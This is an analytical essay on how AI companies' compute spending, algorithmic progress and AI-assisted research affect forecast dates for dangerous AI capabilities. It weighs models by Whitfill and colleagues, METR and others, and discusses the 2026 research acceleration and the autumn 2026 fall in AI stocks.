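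The fit is good, but it covers only part of the model. The algorithms are the same within each family, so the test shows how training compute affects the time horizon but not whether experimental compute drives better algorithms. Support for the effect of experimental compute comes mainly from one company, OpenAI, whose research compute and time horizons both rose steadily from 2018 to 2025. Anything else that grew steadily in those years, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit just as well. The claim that compute caused the growth therefore depends more on the model's assumptions than on its data, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive.

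Some of the flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve that allows for the remaining flattening fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and implies that each further increase in the time horizon takes more compute than the last.

### What the model forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into dates using OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as OpenAI planned for 2029–2030. Under those plans, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

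With that slowdown, AI systems reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress toward it has to happen after compute growth slows. Any flattening in the curve makes the delays longer. One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive two years late in the main forecast and seven years late in the version that allows for flattening.

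The answer therefore depends heavily on the last link in the chain, from ability to danger. If systems become dangerous at a level they will reach before 2028, a slowdown after 2028 does not move the deadline. If danger requires much longer tasks or much higher reliability, the same slowdown could delay the deadline by most of a decade. Nobody knows which time horizon to use, and time horizon may be the wrong measure, since a system could be dangerous because it is good at hacking or persuasion rather than at finishing long software projects.

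The forecast dates are now outdated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, systems would reach more of the milestones before any slowdown begins. OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. But a bigger plan doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown, because a company that reaches a high level of spending early has less room to increase it later.

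### Adding people to the model

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so hiring more researchers makes no difference. The second, which follows from the first, is that there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more chips. If research labour is never the bottleneck, AI systems that do research can't speed up progress either. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would hold only until such a process began.

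They relax the first assumption by letting researchers and experimental compute contribute jointly to progress. If α is the weight on labour, the growth formula becomes

growth of H = γ × [(1 + λ/δ × (1 − α)) × growth of compute + λ/δ × α × growth of staff].

They set α at 0.67 and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. By a rough calculation, halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, rather than 50.

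Giving people two thirds of the weight in research changes little because training compute still raises the time horizon directly, whoever finds the algorithms, and because staff grow much more slowly than compute. At the growth rates in the table above, compute contributes about seven times as much to progress as new staff do. If compute grows more slowly because investors have lost interest, hiring will probably slow as well, which brings back the full 50 percent.

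The value of α is doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues take it from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but a summary posted with that essay gives the two-thirds weight to compute, which would leave one third for labour. Swapping the weights makes little difference, though. Halving compute growth would then cut progress by about 47 percent.

A larger problem is that the calculation counts only human staff. If AI systems take over more of the research, effective labour could grow as fast as compute. If it did, and didn't slow when compute slowed, halving the growth of compute would cut progress by only about a third. The real cut would probably be larger, because AI systems doing research need compute to run.

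How far spending brings the date forward also depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One of their two methods suggested that developers can readily use labour in place of compute. The other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, suggested that they need both. If labour is a good substitute, spending on chips affects the date less than Whitfill and colleagues' main model implies.

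### High spending and rising spending

If progress is proportional to compute growth, it depends on how fast developers' spending rises rather than on how much they spend. If they held capabilities spending at today's record level, their compute would still grow by 49 percent a year as chips improved, but on a logarithmic scale that is only about a quarter of the recent rate. In the model, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then take about 29 months to double.

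This happens because each doubling of the time horizon requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so a budget that was large enough for the last doubling is too small for the next.

A permanent increase in the level of spending has a smaller effect. If developers doubled their budgets tomorrow, and the budgets then grew at the same rate as before, compute would reach every later level about five months early, because it currently doubles about every five months. The gain would be the same however far off the deadline was.

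Growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, world sales of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's threefold annual growth in spending, combined with better chips, implies that its compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If both grew 4.5-fold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about the end of 2028. After that, they could grow no faster than the supply.

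Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the delay between planning an AI project and using it rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Investors also prefer to see returns from one stage before paying for the next, so longer delays slow growth. At OpenAI's earlier growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The longer delays would move that to about 2035.

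The slowdown has not yet shown up in the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose compute spending has grown faster than 2.2-fold a year since then. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days. The argument about delays is better evidence that fast growth must end eventually than that it will end soon.

### Models in which money matters less

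Other forecasters expect dangerous abilities even if compute grows more slowly. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast of when AI systems would match the best human programmers while working much faster and in greater numbers. With every input set to its middle value, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one of those five years came from slower expected growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, and about one more from recognising that software research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. The other three came from updated estimates and from a smaller expected speed-up from AI systems that help with research before they can do all the coding.

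A one-year delay is much smaller than the one Whitfill and colleagues found, but η can't be calculated from it, because the change covered staff as well as compute and the forecast gives no single figure for the slowdown. In most of the project's simulations, more than half of the progress comes from better software. Developing that software still requires compute for experiments, so that progress also depends on spending.

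METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) goes further in the same direction. In this model, people work only on the research tasks that AI systems can't yet do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the number of people available for each remaining one. Research output depends on this labour and on compute. The research improves software, which leads to more automation. The model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then ever more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Even with this slowdown, AI systems do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by 2032 in the median run.

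The relative weight of labour and compute has little effect on the forecast date. METR's explanation is that both inputs grow quickly, so progress is fast whichever one counts for more. This does not show that money hardly matters, because the published sensitivity analysis holds the growth of compute fixed while varying the other quantities, and so does not test what would happen if compute stopped growing. METR also names a slowdown in compute and labour around 2030 as part of what could keep superhuman AI researchers from arriving before 2036. The model does show that the date need not be much later if compute grows more slowly than it has, provided that automation makes up the difference.

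*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Its assumption about compute falls between these models and Whitfill and colleagues'. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. This relationship is assumed rather than measured. More capable AI systems also make research more productive, so speed doesn't depend on spending alone. In the paper's main scenario, which starts when AI systems can do all of a developer's coding, research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute by the time AI systems outperform top human experts.

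### From a spending change to years

Suppose the deadline is five years away if capabilities spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold. A spending cut would change the deadline by a different amount under each of three rules for how progress depends on compute.

- Strong dependence: progress is proportional to the growth of compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model.
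- Medium dependence: research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.
- Weak dependence: only 37 percent of progress comes from compute, and better software supplies the rest at the same pace whatever developers spend. The 37 percent is the logarithmic share of compute when it grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows fivefold, which are METR's starting figures.

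The weak rule gives spending a smaller effect than either METR or the AI Futures Project does, since both let software progress depend partly on compute. The table shows how much later the deadline would arrive.

| Change in spending from now on | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much every year, with the same growth | 5 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Growth of 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
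| No growth | 16 years | 8.8 years | 2.0 years |

The strong column comes from dividing the remaining distance by the new growth rate. Five years at a logarithmic rate of 1.65 is a distance of 8.26, which takes 20.7 years to cover at a rate of 0.40, with only the chips improving. The medium column comes from adding up the square root of compute year by year until the total matches what the original five years would have produced. AI systems that speed up research don't change this calculation as long as the original deadline is still five years away, because the speed-up at each level of ability is the same on both paths.

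The largest figures are the least reliable. The estimate of sixteen extra years holds only if chips keep improving at the same pace for two decades in a market that has stopped growing, and nobody finds a cheaper way to build capable systems. The table also assumes that all the leading developers cut spending. If only one does, the date depends on how much the others spend.

Halving the budget delays developers by at most five months, while slower growth delays them by years because it is a much larger cut. By the fifth year, spending that grows 3.5-fold a year is about 525 times its starting level. Holding spending flat would cut that year's budget by more than 99 percent, compared with 50 percent if the budget were halved.

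The date sensitivity follows from the smaller kind of change, in this case one percent more spending in every year until the deadline. Under strong dependence,

η = 1/(r × T),

where r is the logarithmic growth rate of compute and T is the remaining time. With r at 1.65 and five years left, η is about 0.12, so one percent more spending brings the deadline forward by about two days. Medium dependence gives almost the same figure, and weak dependence gives 0.05. With only two years left, the values are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.11, because the same few days are a larger part of the time that remains.

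Comparing the boom with no growth gives a similar range. Average spending over the five years is about 84 times as high on the growing path as on the flat one. The higher spending cuts the remaining time from 20.7 years to five under strong dependence and from seven to five under weak dependence, which implies an η of 0.32 and 0.08 respectively.

A reasonable range for η is therefore about 0.05 to 0.3. It could be higher if spending levelled off, because compute would then grow slowly and extra money would matter for longer. With five years left and only the chips improving, η would be 0.5 under strong dependence and about 0.3 under medium dependence. At present growth rates, η would reach 1 only under strong dependence and with a deadline about seven months away. Whitfill and colleagues' formula isn't reliable over so short a time, because it describes long-run growth.

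For a field with steady effort, a tenfold rise in capabilities spending calls for about twice the safety effort if η is 0.3, and about 12 percent more if η is 0.05. A tenfold worse budget ratio therefore greatly exaggerates how much worse the field's position is, unless money has an equally weak effect on safety research. Even with a low η, spending that grows 3.5-fold a year can remove many years, though a one percent increase removes only a couple of days.

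## Causes of fast progress other than spending

The range of 0.05 to 0.3 for η came from three rules about how progress depends on compute, which differ mostly in how much progress would happen anyway. People who doubt that spending determines the date usually have in mind better algorithms, skilled researchers, new data or AI systems that help with research. All of these speed up progress, but spending can pay for even a very large cause. η depends on whether one percent more spending would have produced more of these things.

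### Better algorithms

A much-cited 2024 estimate is that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000. If spending had little effect on how quickly researchers made these improvements, it had little effect on a large part of AI progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to do equally well. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with a pre-2017 design. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous published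 figures for what they couldn't test, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor when they varied the size of the models. The LSTM, an older design, gains less from extra compute than the Transformer, which today's language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times to match a stronger one. Extrapolating both trends to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and this benefit also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they extrapolate for 2017 to 2023.

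As a result, measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If developers build ever larger Transformers with the same design, the models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. The gain over LSTMs grows without any new invention because developers buy more compute, which increases the Transformer's existing advantage.

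The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period, and efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year in this reconstruction. If the efficiency gains were independent of spending, compute would account for 66 percent of the combined progress. If 88 percent of them follow from scale, compute's share rises to 96 percent. The second figure overstates the role of spending, because somebody had to invent the Transformer and no budget could have got the same results from an LSTM. Still, once the Transformer existed, each further increase in compute made it more valuable.

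The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is tiny by current standards, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The two innovations still account for most of the gains if the gap between the curves is 25 percent larger or smaller. Another limitation is that the study stops at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

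Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept paying for larger training runs. If budgets stopped growing, the same researchers might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. Algorithmic progress would then slow less than the 88 percent figure suggests.

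### Researchers and data

Skilled researchers are scarce, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a possible bottleneck. AI agents may be able to code an experiment but lack the "taste" to judge which experiments are worth running. But researchers' salaries are part of capabilities spending. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

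The staff's share of the budget also gives a rough estimate of how much extra staff contribute. A developer that spends sensibly will keep hiring until a dollar of salary adds as much to research as a dollar of compute. At that point, one percent more staff raises total research effort by about a third of a percent, because staff account for about a third of the budget. This assumes that the developer judges the trade-off correctly, which is difficult in a field that changes this fast.

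Money affects talent less across the whole industry. When one company outbids another for a well-known researcher, capabilities spending rises but the number of researchers stays the same. Higher pay draws in people from physics or finance, but they need time to become useful. With a deadline two years away, most extra spending on star salaries probably has little effect on the date.

Better data is another possible cause. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, holds that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, an apparently better method is often the same method with cleaner text or better practice tasks. The experimental support is moderate. Gundlach and colleagues cite one modern dataset whose creators report a tenfold reduction in compute, but most older datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

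Filtering web text seems to give a one-time gain, but developers can keep paying experts to write more practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may soon be able to write them too. Hardly any figures exist for spending on data, so its share of developers' budgets is a guess. Developers mostly buy their data, either directly or by paying for the compute that generates and sorts it. If data explains part of what people call algorithmic progress, that part depends on money more than the name suggests.

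### AI systems that speed up AI research

The strongest current argument that spending alone doesn't explain fast progress is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong AI's help must be for progress to keep compounding. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

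- How much research improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so in the long run one percent more effort brings about one percent better algorithms.
- How much algorithms improve ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
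- How much ability improves research. This is the unknown, the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index. Call it x.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × x is greater than 1, so x must be at least about 0.15, or 15 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of x by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overstated the gain, so the true figure would be even lower.

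However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and x has probably been rising. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15 percent condition if the models gained fewer than about seven points over the same period. Both figures are people's reports about their own work, which is only one input to research, so the condition could easily remain unmet. I would not treat the gap between 9 and 15 percent as a safety margin.

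Even a loop too weak to sustain itself increases how much progress money can buy. At 9 percent per point, each pass through the loop produces a further improvement about 0.56 times as large as the one before. One percent more training compute therefore eventually leads to 0.56 percent better algorithms, then another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3 percent.

Running AI researchers also takes compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. AI progress and capabilities spending also drive each other in a slower loop, since better systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in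 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

### Research that cannot be split up fast enough

If AI systems can do research, a developer with enough chips could run millions of them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026, Epoch AI) explains why this may help less than forecasting models assume. A second factory doubles the number of cars produced, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

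In the standard models, progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them before starting the next round. AI research has the same problem, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run shorter. Researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work.

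Trammell therefore caps useful research effort at the lower of two quantities, the effort available and the amount that current methods of dividing work can absorb. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the cap rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, progress accelerates just as the standard models predict.
- If it rises faster than the technology being improved but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
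- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fairly similar experiment, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers use for speed contests. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars, while money spent on human contributors kept bringing results. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and they may have run out of easy ideas, which would be a different problem from having too many workers.

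Automated researchers can share code and notes instantly, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how much work can go on in parallel. Spending can also raise the cap on parallel work by funding research into better ways of coordinating agents. But whenever that cap is the binding limit, buying more researchers has no effect on the date, and spending matters only through larger training runs and work on raising the cap.

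### A missing idea

Some people expect the date to depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet. A reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives this view some support. In it, rare design changes produced most of the efficiency gains, and all the small refinements together produced less than a factor of ten, so future progress may also have to wait for a new design. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents could be good at improving benchmark scores but poor at finding major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

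Even if this is right, spending can still matter. Suppose that finding the idea takes 10,000 serious attempts, and that the number of attempts each year is proportional to the budget. With a steady budget, one percent more money means one percent more attempts a year, and the idea arrives one percent sooner. That makes η equal to 1, far higher than under any of the compute rules at current growth rates. If attempts grow 5.2-fold a year, like training compute, η falls back to about 0.12 with five years left, because four fifths of the attempts happen in the final year.

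When progress depends on a missing idea, η is near 0 only if attempts to find it don't depend on budgets, perhaps because one person will discover it by thinking, or if each attempt has to build on the last. The history of the Transformer is some evidence against the first possibility. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models and large in big ones, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook such ideas without the compute to test them at scale.

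### Power, chips and permits

Physical limits would slow progress, but they also give reason to doubt that spending alone determines its pace. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress up to 2030, and equally plausible that progress will continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Cunningham and colleagues add that the wider economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger AI budgets.

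Local opposition is already stopping some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. But four technology companies plan to spend more than eight times that $85 billion in 2026 alone, and a developer that loses one site can often build at another.

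When supply is fixed, extra money raises prices. One company can still get more chips by outbidding the others, but the industry gets no more compute, and its η falls towards 0. Over a longer period, the same money pays for power stations and chip factories. Since a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, extra spending during a shortage does much less to bring forward a date two years away than one ten years away. Physical limits could therefore delay the date by years while making an extra dollar almost useless for bringing it forward.

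### 2026 as a test

In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, progress can speed up only if compute grows faster. Progress did speed up in 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Compute could explain this only if its logarithm grew 1.9 times as fast as before, which means compute growing about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold. The growth in the accounts is far smaller. Anthropic's computing bill rose 4.3-fold in a year, so its compute would have grown only 6.4-fold even if every dollar bought 49 percent more performance. OpenAI's compute has grown about 4.5-fold.

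Part of the change could come from the tests, because METR has added new and harder tasks, and most of its tasks involve software. However, the latest tasks don't fully explain the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of an earlier update, had already found growth of about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up so much of compute spending that developers could no longer multiply it many times over without greatly raising the total. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

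Results on other tests are less uniform. Epoch AI compared four measures of ability. On three of them, the data fit well with a jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Several things changed within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer, so the data can't show which was responsible.

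The most detailed evidence about causes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI help, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

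Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that including the unreleased models rules this out.

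In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall research would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, because experiments also need compute. Cotra's figure is higher. Algorithms are only one part of AI progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed is the square of that, or roughly four to nine times as much. By now it would be about ten times, since the easiest ideas have already been found.

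These calculations leave out the possibility that Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that Anthropic had good reason to do so, and that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, and a company whose researchers become K times as productive should use K times the research compute. Dividing METR's 80 percent in proportion to the two exponents credits AI help with 44 percent and research compute with 36 percent, leaving 20 percent unexplained.

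Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the same evidence the opposite way. He believes that labour has accelerated while compute growth has not, and concludes that a shortage of compute cannot have been holding research back very strongly. He still thinks that a shortage might hold it back later, and that full automation may or may not lead to a runaway acceleration.

Company totals support Davidson's view, but not decisively. Anthropic's compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year, so a 4.3-fold increase is close to its trend. In Tadepalli's model, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5 times the labour and 2.5 times the research compute, or 5.3 times the labour alone. For research compute to rise that far above trend, most of the increase would have had to come from chips that had been training models or serving customers, which is possible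 because chips can move between uses. Tadepalli's even division also assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute before it. By his calculation, AI help would account for the full 80 percent if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

Better data may settle this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Figures covering several years would be more useful, because the disagreement is about change over time.

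OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in November, shows an even sharper break. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Compute alone could have produced the faster fall only if it had grown by a factor of tens of thousands a year. One unusually large training run could account for some of the drop, but better methods or data must account for most of it.

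Google DeepMind is the main exception. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October statement.

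The fastest progress came without a matching rise in compute growth, so the strict spending-only view fails this test. Still, the same progress might not have happened on a smaller budget, because the AI systems that helped Anthropic's researchers were developed over several years of rapidly growing compute and need more compute to run.

### What the other causes do to the date sensitivity

A simple formula shows how each cause affects η. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Let s be the percentage by which one percent more spending, in every year from now on, raises effective compute at the deadline, and let g be the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute at that point. Then

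η = s/(g × T).

When progress is steady, g × T is the distance still to cover, so η is s divided by that distance. If a cause that money doesn't buy raises g, T falls in the same proportion and η stays the same. Such a cause can take years off the remaining time without changing how sensitive that time is to spending in percentage terms.

The table starts from a deadline five years away, with training compute growing 5.2-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year. The distance to the deadline is the same in every row.

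| What drives algorithms | Remaining time | η | Time saved by 1 percent more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute drives them | 5 years | 0.12 | 2.2 days |
| Compute drives them, but half of any extra money goes into higher prices | 5 years | 0.06 | 1.1 days |
| They improve regardless of spending | 5 years | 0.07 | 1.3 days |
| They improve regardless of spending, twice as fast | 3.6 years | 0.07 | 0.9 days |
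| AI help, which doubles their speed with each fifth of the distance | 2.1 years | 0.17 | 1.3 days |

In the row for AI help, one percent more compute today saves as many days as it would without feedback, even though the remaining time is much shorter. This may be surprising, because people often cite feedback as a reason why budgets will stop mattering. In this example, the extra compute makes AI systems slightly more able from the start, so every later speed-up also comes earlier. If developers add the same one percent only when a fifth of the distance is left, it saves less than five hours. With feedback, spending before the acceleration therefore saves far more time than spending during it.

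Limits on dividing research reduce s, because additional researchers add nothing once the limit is reached, though larger training runs still help. Scarce talent has a similar effect over a few years. Data that developers can buy belongs with compute, in the first row. Two cases could take η outside the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.3. A completely fixed supply of chips pushes it towards 0, and a missing idea could put it anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on whether money buys more attempts at finding the idea.

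## Whether lower investment would give time back

If capabilities spending brings the deadline closer, a fall in spending should push it back. The deadline depends on what AI companies spend on compute, which can move separately from their share prices for years. The sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 therefore did not necessarily give safety researchers more time.

### What fell in autumn 2026

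The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report on 5 November, recorded a fall of up to 11.2 percent in the main index of chip shares. CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to build AI data centres and rent them out, had lost at least half their value in a month. Shares in the biggest buyers of chips fell much less that day, with Amazon down 2.5 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, down 2 percent. Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and a Democratic victory in the midterm elections that might slow data-centre construction. None of these worries implies that AI systems had stopped improving, so the fall is weak evidence about how far away the deadline is.

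A week earlier, the large buyers had told investors that they would spend more in 2027. In the company statements that Fitzgerald collected, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than its $220 billion for 2026, and Google expected its capital spending to "increase significantly". Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 percent the day after it confirmed its plans, mostly because its earnings and revenue had disappointed investors.

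All of those statements came before 5 November, so they can't show how the companies responded to the crash. Analysts who wrote that day still expected spending to grow. The investment bank Jefferies put the consensus forecast for capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $1.04 trillion in 2027, about 40 percent more than in 2026, as reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). But one of the bank's columnists thought the spending race might peak in 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the usually optimistic analyst Dan Ives, who expected spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027 but now expected its growth rate to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

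Growth in compute purchases was already expected to slow. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending at nine American and Chinese cloud companies will rise 106 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027. If a dollar continues to buy 49 percent more compute each year, these companies' compute purchases will grow about 3.1-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027. On a logarithmic scale, growth in 2027 would be a little over three quarters as fast as in 2026.

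### How closely spending follows the market

Todd's *AI stocks could crash*, written before the boom reached its present size, treated a crash as quite likely because Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Todd guessed that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of the time left. Nvidia lost 60 percent of its value in 2022, yet by Epoch AI's figures, training compute has grown fivefold a year from 2020 to the present. However, AI investment was much smaller in 2022, and large companies could more easily pay for it out of their profits.

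A reader argued that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment, because it depends on exponential growth in money and staff that a crash would interrupt. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way to invest, so a shortage of capital would hardly have slowed its products.

In reply, Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI considerably, but said a crash would not necessarily cause one, because the large cloud companies earn fairly steady revenue. He added that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut today might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have attracted more money by then. The reader partly conceded, and now thinks lower investment and weaker progress are less likely to keep reinforcing each other.

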